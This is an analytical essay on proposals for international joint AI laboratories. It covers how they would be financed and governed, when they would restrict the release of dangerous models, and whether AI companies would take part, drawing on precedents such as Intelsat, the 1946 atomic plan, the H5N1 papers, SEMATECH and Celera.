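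Goldstein and Salib care more about preventing a war than about income. They fear that a country falling behind in AI might attack before its rival became unbeatable. The leader could remove the danger by sharing its model and would lose little by doing so, but neither side could be sure the other was not hiding a better one. Goldstein and Salib would therefore merge the talent, knowledge and IP of two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one lab ahead of all others. It would train a single base model and adapt it separately for each country.

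The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, which is the most original part of the plan. Without this, a country with the same model but 10,000 times fewer chips could run 10,000 times fewer copies of it. Goldstein and Salib don't say who would own the base model, whether either country could license its version abroad, or what would happen to the merged IP if the partners fell out. Other countries have no role in the plan.

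The Global Public Benefit AI Lab would rely most heavily on income. In its 2024 plan, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative seeks at least $15 billion for the lab, mostly through project finance, in which investors are repaid from the project's earnings, as with a toll road. States and companies would sign contracts for licences and services before the lab had built anything. The lab would also rent out infrastructure and charge for safety certificates. Private investors would receive non-voting shares, and companies that contributed IP would get part of the revenue and permanent access to the lab's core technology.

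The lab would require open-source code for nearly all critical components but would not publish dangerously powerful weights. Customers would probably pay most for those weights, so openness would reduce the lab's income less than one might expect.

The finances are harder to believe. The Initiative expects the lab to become financially independent in three or four years, but it says investment must grow five to ten times a year unless AI becomes much more efficient. Even with fivefold growth, an investment of $15 billion would have to reach almost $1.9 trillion after three years. The lab's revenue would also be harder to forecast over decades than a toll road's, because a model may lose most of its customers when a rival releases a better one.

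### The largest shareholder and the poorest customers

MacAskill accepts that his plan under-represents most of humanity. He argues that the United States would probably not join on worse terms, and that the likely alternative is an AGI controlled by the United States alone. Under his plan, other countries would at least get a say in the major decisions. He hopes they would form a coalition before talks began and bargain with their control over chip-making equipment and access to their markets.

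Intelsat's history gives this answer some support. The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Like the 1964 agreement, MacAskill's treaty is temporary, with permanent arrangements due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first.

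But in the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, while Forethought's report on Intelsat notes that an American lead in AI might grow. Intelsat's members could also build their own satellites, and several later did. Members of the project MacAskill proposes would have promised not to train rival models, so they would have little leverage when renegotiating with the United States.

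Bostrom answers the charge that open investment is unfair by comparing it with nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, and at 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Governments and charities could also buy shares for people who can't afford them. This is a reasonable argument against nationalisation, but it doesn't show that open investment is fairer than an Intelsat-style organisation that sets aside a tenth of its equity to be shared among all countries in good standing. Against that plan, Bostrom relies more on the practical advantages that a company is quicker to set up than a treaty organisation and that private investors can pay for it.

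One reader objected that open investment would legitimise an enormous windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who the reader thought had made the world more dangerous. A reply proposed higher taxes on the largest gains, such as an extra 10 per cent on income above $1 trillion. The tax would help poor people in the countries that collected it, but it would help poor people elsewhere only if those countries shared the revenue.

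A poor country could initially join Intelsat for at most about $250,000, because the smallest share was 0.05 per cent and the operating agreement capped the members' total investment at $500 million. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the same share of that would be $500 million. Few poor countries could pay this, which is why the free tenth matters so much in his plan.

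For most of them, the price of access would matter more than the dividend. Intelsat's rule of equal rates meant that when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. MacAskill's treaty has no such rule, but could easily include one.

Intelsat's poor members also helped to pay for giving work to firms outside the United States. European governments wanted contracts for their own firms, and by the fourth generation of satellites, companies outside the United States had 35 per cent of the work. According to the *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, this added an estimated $4.4 million to the cost, which members without a space industry had to share. Argentina proposed that Intelsat compensate such countries with technical assistance, but no other member had supported the idea by the end of 1968. An AI facility could face a similar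 dispute over data centres. MacAskill would put half of them outside the United States to limit that country's power, although he expects electricity to cost more there. Customers everywhere might have to pay the difference.

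## Hold back what is dangerous

A jointly owned business would keep its models on its own computers because it sells access to them. Other people would keep the models there because someone could use a copy to do serious harm. They mainly argue that a facility can publish a withheld result later if it turns out to be harmless, but can't take back a dangerous one after publishing it.

Supporters of restricted release disagree about how to handle a result before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Some would keep everything inside the facility until reviewers clear it. Others would publish most results and restrict the rest according to the hazard.

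### The atomic plan of 1946

American officials and scientists developed the case for a closed international facility just after the Second World War. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee on how to control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the panel of advisers that wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

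The panel proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium, run all the dangerous plants and do the research on explosives. It thought it would not be enough for countries to promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. Countries and companies could still do safe work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. If a country built its own enrichment plant, everyone would know it had broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

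This is also the best argument for giving one AI facility a monopoly. If only the joint facility may train powerful models, inspectors who find a large training run anywhere else don't have to work out its purpose.

The panel also hoped to make some nuclear fuel safe to hand out by "denaturing" it, or mixing in material that would make it hard to use in a bomb. Within weeks, a group of Manhattan Project scientists warned that denaturing alone could not remove the danger. The safeguards that developers train into AI models have the same weakness, since anyone with the weights can remove them.

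The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative still lists the Baruch Plan among the models for its laboratory. In August 1946 the United States adopted national secrecy instead. Its Atomic Energy Act automatically restricted information about making atomic weapons and nuclear fuel, even if a private citizen had worked it out, until a government commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

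### One laboratory for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) apply the idea of an international monopoly to AI. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train a model using more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs and would restrict exports of AI chips, which are easier to track than algorithms. Companies could keep developing narrow systems, such as those that analyse medical images or detect fraud.

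MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups on computers not connected to the internet. They would sign non-disclosure agreements, could go to prison for breaking them, and would promise not to do similar work after they left. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, adds security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses.

ITER's members get a licence to most of what the project generates, but MAGIC's members would not automatically see its research. Staff would have to vet their work thoroughly before sharing it with other researchers, even those from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of MAGIC discovering how to get the same capability from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand and control. If MAGIC published the method, someone could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful, and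 so more dangerous.

Members would instead receive finished products. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first to be scientific, perhaps a disease cure found with a narrow AI system. MAGIC would check that it was safe to release, then provide it to all members. If MAGIC later built general models that it could control, member states might deploy them and divide the profits fairly, though the proposal has no formula for this.

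The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while he was working on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. The project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, is therefore poor evidence that governments can keep a large project secret, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as such. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the think tank RAND found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A joint facility would have that help, but its staff would come from several countries whose interests might later diverge.

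### A laboratory modelled on virus research

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, would leave more AI development outside the joint laboratory. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world:

| Risk to global safety | Who could develop the system |
| --- | --- |
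| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Licensed developers who meet common international standards |
| Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory, for shared global priorities |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safeguards exist |

A political council would set the thresholds with advice from a scientific commission. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues mention a possible benchmark from nuclear power, where plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Scientists can't yet estimate such a figure reliably for an AI model, so regulators would consider a reasonable range of estimates and act on the most cautious ones.

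CIGI followed this with a design for the laboratory itself in October 2025. Cass-Beggs and colleagues looked to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where researchers study the most dangerous viruses, for operating rules and ways of making decisions. They also considered how the proposed laboratory could prevent leaks of sensitive information, and what it should do if its research revealed a threat to global security.

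Biologists have long matched their precautions to the risk. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, an essay about the standard American biosafety manual, highlights two of the manual's principles. More dangerous organisms need stricter containment, and when there is too little evidence to judge the danger, a laboratory should use stronger safeguards than it may turn out to need. A joint AI facility could adopt both principles, for instance by keeping a new model off the internet until testing is finished.

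High-containment biology is not a precedent for concentrating research in one place. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 69 Level 4 laboratories were operating, under construction or planned, compared with 25 about a decade earlier. It also reported that countries had not agreed on how to make sure these laboratories were safe. The laboratories contain the viruses they study but usually publish what they learn about them. Containment isn't enough if other people can use a paper to make the same virus or, in AI research, the same model.

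### A treaty that restricts the research itself

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to halt progress worldwide towards superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They mention a jointly monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

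Article VIII of the draft covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes better training methods, ways to train large models outside monitored data centres, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would classify such research as "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research under supervision. Nobody could do banned research, and member states could not fund, teach, publish or host it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

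The scope of Article VIII depends heavily on its wording. Scher and colleagues would restrict only new training methods that "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. A broader version, *Article VIII* on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, covers any change in how developers create frontier models that makes the models more capable or efficient. The website accompanies a 2025 book arguing for such a treaty. Scher and colleagues' wording would probably allow a training method that made a frontier model 5 per cent cheaper to run, but the website's version would restrict it.

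Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule as a precedent but acknowledge that nobody has settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An international ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question in every member country that protects free speech. It would also have to cover people who made a restricted discovery by accident, and the draft asks each country to set up a secure way for them to report it.

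Under the website's *Article XIII*, an international agency could require tests of models that members had trained within the treaty's limits. Officials from other countries might learn which tests the agency had run and see a summary of the results, but they could not use the models unless the owners agreed. The agency's director-general could share detailed information with members or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

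Article XIII protects each country's models from the others, whereas a member-only licence lets each country use what the others have made. That protection makes sense if members train their models separately and mainly want assurance that nobody is building something dangerous. In a joint facility, the facility itself would own the models, and its members would still have to agree on when to grant access.

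### Three ways to release a model

Much of what an AI laboratory produces is probably harmless, and a closed facility would delay or lose the benefits of publishing it. The Centre for Future Generations wants openness to be the default. Its 2025 blueprint for a European laboratory sets out three ways to release a model, adapted from a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, with tighter restrictions for more capable models.

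| Hazard | Who gets the model | What the laboratory can do about a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low enough for open release | Anyone, including the weights | Warn people and improve the next version |
| Too high for open release | Qualified firms get the weights in return for funding the laboratory's programmes | End the licence and demand that the firm delete its copy |
| Extreme | Customers get only hosted access | Block a customer or switch the model off |

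Suppose the laboratory trains a translation model, one that is good at finding software flaws, and one that could help a biologist make a virus more dangerous. It might publish the translation model and give the weights of the software model to qualified security firms, which could sell services based on it. It would keep the biology model on its own computers, where staff could check who used it and refuse suspicious requests.

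The plan has no rule for a model that is too dangerous for anyone outside the laboratory to use, although the laboratory's detailed safety rules could add one. CIGI's prohibition on systems that pose an unacceptable risk would partly fill this gap, because the laboratory would not build such systems.

The Centre for Future Generations would also divide the laboratory's research into two security tiers. Its 2024 report uses RAND's five-level scale, on which level 1 should stop amateurs and level 5 might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Most research would be in the lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, where scientists could share it and work with private companies. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would hold sensitive work on cyber defence and models that exceeded the laboratory's risk thresholds. In-house teams would do nearly all the upper-tier research, with few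 outside partners.

The Centre for Future Generations expects a laboratory costing billions of euros to attract attackers with budgets of up to about $10 million per operation. It recommends RAND's security level 3 for model weights as an immediate priority, but RAND designed that level for attackers with budgets of about $1 million. The laboratory would therefore need stronger security than level 3 before it trained its first upper-tier model. Otherwise, attackers might steal the weights, however carefully the laboratory had planned their release.

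Two boards would decide on major releases. A Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would propose what to do with a model, and a Member Representative Board of politicians from the participating countries would approve or reject the proposal. The experts would not answer to the laboratory's executive director, though the politicians would appoint them. Countries that invested more could have more votes, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

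The effect of the supermajority depends on what happens when the politicians can't agree. Suppose a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and countries with 40 per cent consider a model too dangerous to publish. If the laboratory needs approval to publish, those countries can keep the model closed. If it can publish unless the board votes for a restriction, the other 60 per cent can block the restriction. The blueprint does not specify which rule applies, so the founders would have to write one into the agreement.

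### The dispute over bird flu

Biologists faced a choice like this in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The two teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* that summer.

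In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Governments would give the full papers to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers paused this kind of research.

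The US government had no system for choosing who should see the full papers and could not set one up quickly. In February 2012 participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both in full after a delay. The American advisory board changed its mind in March after reviewing revised versions, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

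The advisers had some good reasons for changing their minds. For example, Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air did not die from the virus. But experts acting in good faith had reached opposite conclusions within four months. They also reviewed the work years after the US government had funded it, and after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta.

No known outbreak has come from either paper. This doesn't prove the board was right to approve them, because a rare disaster could still happen. It also doesn't show that withholding the details would have worked, since many people had already seen them.

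Funders have since tried to identify dangerous work earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, advises funders to screen proposals quickly before the research starts, so that they can approve the low-risk ones and spend their time on the others. Similarly, under the blueprint for the European AI laboratory, the laboratory's leaders would assign each programme to a security tier after three months of preparation. But screening can't catch everything, because a harmless-looking proposal may lead to a dangerous result. Biologists have not settled the matter either. In September, Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026) covered feedback on new American guidance for high-risk research.

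A joint AI facility could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance who would receive restricted results and how. But it couldn't make experts agree, and a trained model is harder to judge than a paper about one virus because it has so many uses.

### Publishing attacks on encryption

The AI company Anthropic faced a similar choice this year when its model Claude Mythos Preview found attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One was on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. The other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

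According to The Hacker News (2026), the model developed and checked the HAWK attack in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer, but the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Anthropic announced the result the same day on a forum run by NIST, the US standards agency that is considering HAWK. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at risk and gave NIST useful information before it decided.

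Publication also gave HAWK's designers a reason to reconsider how much security the scheme provides. Anthropic's estimate of the work needed to break the next version up, HAWK-512, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ logic-gate operations, which is still impractical. When The Hacker News reviewed the case, the public record did not show whether NIST or the designers would change the scheme in response.

An attack on encryption that people already rely on would be harder to handle. A facility that found one could keep the method secret and urge organisations to switch to a different cipher. They could then start to protect themselves without learning how the attack worked, but they would have to trust the facility about how urgent the switch was.

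Even so, cryptography is probably one of the easier fields in which to separate dangerous results from safe ones. Cryptographers agree on what it means to break a cipher, and they know which systems people use and whom to warn. The facility could warn the people who can fix a weakness before it publishes anything, as is done with flaws in ordinary software. The Centre for Future Generations proposes an upper-tier unit for this, which would assess reports of AI-related risks and pass them to the right authority.

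A board of politicians that gets quarterly reports could not respond to dangerous discoveries quickly enough. The facility could, for example, let a safety officer withhold any result for 30 days while outside experts examine it, and require the board's approval for a longer delay. This would allow the facility to stop a dangerous release at once without letting a single official suppress a result permanently.

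A joint facility would also face a problem that a company does not. If it found a way to break a widely used cipher, each member government would want to protect its own systems, but its intelligence service might want to read everyone else's messages. Telling all the members would give each of them the attack. Telling only the people who could fix the cipher would probably be safer, but the governments that paid for the discovery would have to agree in advance that they might not hear about it until the fix was ready.

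### Mistakes that outsiders can't see

The most common objection to restricted release is that outside scientists can't find mistakes in experiments they have never read about. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that suppressing safety research could slow it down, and that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress. They also quote the head of Anthropic as saying that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. If that is right, a closed facility would know less about its own models than a company with many users.

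Supporters of restricted release reply that outsiders can test a model without owning a copy. Chatham House suggests that a joint facility could be well placed to arrange access for independent researchers, who could compare the safety of several companies' models. The Centre for Future Generations also wants protection for whistleblowers, internal audits with some findings published, and public statements about what the laboratory's models can do, including those still in training. Article XIII would have an international agency, rather than the developer, test the model.

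Testing can reveal that a model helps people make weapons, but it is less likely to reveal that a new training method rests on a mistake. To find such a mistake, outside scientists would need to see the method and repeat the work, so a few of them might need security clearance. The testers would also depend on the facility for access, so it could discourage criticism by not inviting them back. Founders could reduce this risk by letting someone else choose the testers and by giving the testers the right to publish their conclusions, even if they had to leave out dangerous details.

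### Members inside and outside

Secrecy could also divide the members. Countries with scientists in the secure part of the facility would learn how to build advanced models, while the others would receive only finished products. MAGIC would have this division from the start, because Hausenloy and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the ban but only selected people to do the most advanced research. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and would supply the auditors who work inside high-risk organisations elsewhere.

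The Centre for Future Generations says governments must meet strict cybersecurity standards before they can see upper-tier research. This is sensible, since a leak from any one government could expose the research. But a poor country might not be able to afford to meet the standards, even if it had paid its full share of the research costs.

Hausenloy and colleagues answer that countries would still have good reasons to join. Most have no influence over AI companies now, and as members they would get safer AI, shared scientific results and some say in how the technology developed. CIGI's rule that the laboratory may use its restricted systems only for shared global priorities would also limit what member countries could gain. Their scientists could still learn more than anyone else, however, and a promise not to use that knowledge at home would be hard to enforce.

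A facility could narrow the gap by rotating staff from all the members and paying for secure offices in countries that could not afford them. Each extra person and office would make a leak more likely, so the founders would have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of fairness.

### Danger as an excuse

A company or government might also call a result dangerous just to keep it from competitors. The claim would be hard to disprove, because the evidence would be secret too. Under Article XIII, the owner of a model could refuse access for any reason, so it would not even need to claim danger. The director-general could override the owner's secrecy only to reduce the chance of human extinction, so a member that suspected a commercial motive would have no remedy there.

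The three-stage plan has a less obvious version of this problem, because the politicians who decided whether a model was too dangerous to publish would also be deciding whether their own countries got money from it. An open model earns nothing from licences, but qualified firms would pay to use models in the next category, and the Centre for Future Generations expects that hosted access could bring in more than the laboratory's programmes cost. The centre suggests that member countries might share the surplus.

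The Centre for Future Generations says that researchers hiding information without a clear security reason should be a warning sign that could end a programme. Its expert board would have to propose a restriction before the politicians could approve it, and experts without shares in the laboratory or its partner firms would have little to gain from exaggerating the danger.

Stronger rules could remove more of the incentive. The facility could put any surplus from restricted models into safety research, so that no member profited from a restriction. It could also require a written explanation of the danger, which independent experts could read even if the public could not. Each restriction could expire after a year unless those experts renewed it. A company that contributed a secret method could still protect it under a separate trade-secrets clause, without claiming that the method was dangerous.

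Supporters of a closed facility would probably object to the expiry date, since a deadlock among the experts could then release something that nobody could take back. They might accept a yearly review that left the restriction in place until the experts agreed to lift it. That would prevent a release by deadlock, but a company could then keep a rival from getting access by persuading a few experts that some danger remained.

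## Would companies take part?

Rules for sharing a model matter only if the facility can train a good one, and private companies have most of the people and methods needed to do so. Those who favour publication or wide licensing expect enough companies to take part anyway, for the money, the influence or a cheaper model to build on. Sceptics expect the companies with the best methods to stay away from a project whose results they can't keep from their rivals.

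Both sides could be right, because companies can take part in different ways. A company could contribute its secret methods, work for the facility under contract, or use the finished models. OpenAI might refuse to explain how it trains its models but agree to train one for a fee, while a drug company might want only cheap access to the finished model.

### Contributing secret methods

A training method is worth most to a company while its rivals don't have it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. A method that cut that cost by 30 per cent would save about $2 billion, and any rival that learned the method could save as much on a run of the same size. To share the method, the company would want the facility to offer it something worth more than its lead.

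Data may be easier to get. Abecassis and colleagues think some companies might share theirs in return for a licence or preferential access. This seems plausible for companies that don't sell AI. A maker of jet engines could supply its maintenance records and get back a model useful for work on engines, though it would want to know whether other engine makers could use the same model.

Vincent and colleagues suggest that a company might contribute some methods and withhold others, as companies do in large open-source software projects. The members could then use the finished model but might still need the company to train the next one.

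A company that dislikes a public project's rules may start a rival project, as happened in the race to sequence the human genome. The international Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories were expected to post new sequences online within 24 hours. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the genome separately within three years and sell access to the data. Talks between the two sides about working together broke down in early 2000, largely over how long Celera could keep exclusive commercial rights to the combined data.

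Celera's decision to compete may still have helped the public. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams writes that the public project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003 after Celera's launch, and that many observers credited the company with the faster pace. But the public project could finish without Celera because it had its own laboratories and used much the same sequencing technique. A new AI facility may not be able to do its work without companies.

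An international project could try to hire researchers instead of persuading companies to take part. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and hope to "call home" many of them. They also point to Meta, which seemed to struggle to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. However, citations are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because the leading companies publish little about how they do it. Recruits would bring their skill and judgement, but trade secret law would forbid them to bring their former employers' secrets.

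### What rival chipmakers shared

American chipmakers faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when they were losing ground to Japan. In 1987, 14 of them formed SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve chip manufacturing. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the members included nearly all the largest American chip companies and agreed to send good people. Together they paid $100 million a year, and the federal government matched it.

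In SEMATECH's early years, equipment makers that developed tools with the consortium's money had to offer them to its members before selling them to other chipmakers. Some companies outside the consortium, such as Cypress Semiconductor, complained that the government was subsidising their larger competitors. SEMATECH later relaxed the rule, which also suited the equipment makers, because they needed more customers than SEMATECH's 14 members.

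SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing processes for all its members, but they did not want to reveal their best processes to one another. The consortium therefore shifted most of its effort to working with their equipment and materials suppliers. Every member wanted better equipment and could get it without telling the others how it made its chips. Three members left in the early 1990s, some unhappy with this change of direction.

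It is hard to tell how much SEMATECH achieved. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), from the US government's audit office (GAO), concluded that such an alliance could improve an industry's technological position, but that it was unclear whether anyone could repeat it. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* reported that American companies seemed to have stopped losing market share, though it was unclear how much credit the consortium deserved. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) counted only three studies of SEMATECH with any claim to rigour.

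The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as a sign that members were sharing work they would otherwise have duplicated. If so, the companies had a reason to pay for the consortium themselves. They stopped asking for federal money after nine years, when the government had spent about $850 million.

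SEMATECH's example suggests that AI companies might cooperate on things they all need but don't sell, such as security for model weights, tests for dangerous capabilities or software for running large clusters of chips. This does not extend to frontier models, which they do sell. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), which included business leaders and senior officials, the consortium's task was to develop manufacturing technology and transfer it to its members. Its charter did not allow it to produce chips for sale, so it could not compete with them. Founders who gave AI companies the same assurance could not also set up a jointly owned business that sells access to its models.

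### Companies that give their weights away

Some AI companies already publish weights for commercial reasons. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese open models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost.

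A company can give away a model and earn money from what customers need to use it. Amazon rents out computers, so it gains when more people run models on them. Mistral can charge for hosting its models or adapting them to a customer's data. A free model also makes it harder for rivals to charge much for a similar one. Companies with these motives might be content with a joint facility that published its models' weights, especially if others paid for the training.

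But Amazon has also invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. Abecassis and colleagues cite that investment as a sign that the leading companies expect frontier AI to bring lasting advantages. The model Amazon is giving away is well behind the best, so its release doesn't show that Amazon would give away a leading one.

These releases are good evidence that some companies would let a joint facility publish weights, but not that they would share the secret methods used to train the models. A company that wants to keep its methods secret might agree to train a model with them and let the facility publish only the weights. CERN and Mistral have not announced who will own their physics model, so they could choose this arrangement.

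### Working under contract

A contractor gets its fee whatever the facility does with the results. ITER, ESA and Intelsat all found companies to build their equipment, and generally let them keep the inventions they made. An AI company would also have to consider that the engineers and chips it assigned to the facility could not work on its own products, and that if the facility published the model, customers might use that instead of paying for the company's.

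The second problem depends on how good the model is. A leading company might agree to train a model that was a year behind its own, because few of its customers would switch. If the founders wanted the best model in the world and planned to give it away, the company would have to charge for its lost sales as well as its work. A company that was behind would have fewer sales to lose and might welcome the chance to learn at public expense. The facility may therefore find it easier to hire a company that is behind than a leading one.

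The Genesis Mission, a US government programme, gives some idea of what the leading companies will accept. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The order leaves open who will own the results, but requires the energy secretary to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for innovations from AI-directed experiments. The secretary must also draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models, and set security rules for outside partners.

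In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies were evidently willing to be associated with the programme just weeks after the order put off the question of ownership. But the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which commit a company to very little, so they don't show that any of the companies would hand over a valuable method.

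The order also mentions cooperative research and development agreements, a type of contract with well-known terms. Under US law, a company in such an agreement can own what its employees invent, and the government gets a free licence for its own purposes. If government scientists invent something in the project, the company can take an exclusive licence to it in an agreed field. The agency can keep results that would count as trade secrets confidential for up to five years, which is probably longer than most AI models remain useful.

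A joint facility would struggle to match this offer. The US government can give one company an exclusive licence because it doesn't have to satisfy nine other governments, each with companies of its own. American AI companies also have reasons besides intellectual property to please Washington, which is a large customer and decides what they may export. They might refuse the same terms from a group of mid-sized countries.

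### Who builds on open results

Companies that only want to use the facility's models have no secrets to lose, and economists have some evidence on how much they and other users benefit from openness. Much of this evidence comes from Celera, a company that published its draft of the human genome in 2001. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute them, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all.

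Williams compared the 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, and 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories were using 3 per cent of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests and 5.4 per cent of the others.

Part of this gap arose because public laboratories had started with genes they already knew to be medically important, so Celera's were less promising on average. To account for this, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that scientists published more about them once Celera's restrictions ended. She also compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. The two groups had previously attracted similar amounts of research, but scientists' knowledge of the later group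 remained about a year behind through the end of her data. She estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in US patent applications with later research papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests. They compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly determines which genes are patented, and they used this variation as a second method. With both methods, they found that patents had no important effect on later research on average.

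Restrictions on laboratory mice look more like Celera's. DuPont controlled two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. University scientists who wanted to use them had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year, and DuPont could claim rights in what they discovered. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, to drop these terms for academic research. Scientists then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016).

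*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research on these mice with research on mice that the agreements didn't cover. A 2008 draft, based on 2,223 papers that had each introduced new mice, found that the agreements raised citations to the affected papers by about 24 per cent. The increase was 32 per cent for Cre-lox mice but only 21 per cent for Onco mice, probably because some scientists could already get Onco mice from a non-profit laboratory. Most of the extra citations came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with that mouse before, and they took the research into new subjects.

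The most likely reason the findings differ is that patents don't keep anyone from seeing the invention. A scientist could read a patented gene's sequence and start work, and few patent owners sued academics. By contrast, scientists had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data, and had to deal with DuPont before they could properly use its mice. Williams also notes that Celera usually negotiated licences after a company had made its discovery. By then the company had spent its research money and had little bargaining power. Expecting this, some companies may have decided not to start.

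Secret weights under a member-only licence are more like Celera's data than like a patented gene. Outsiders can't get the weights to study them, and a start-up might not build on a model if it doesn't know what it will have to pay later. The facility could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its prices in advance.

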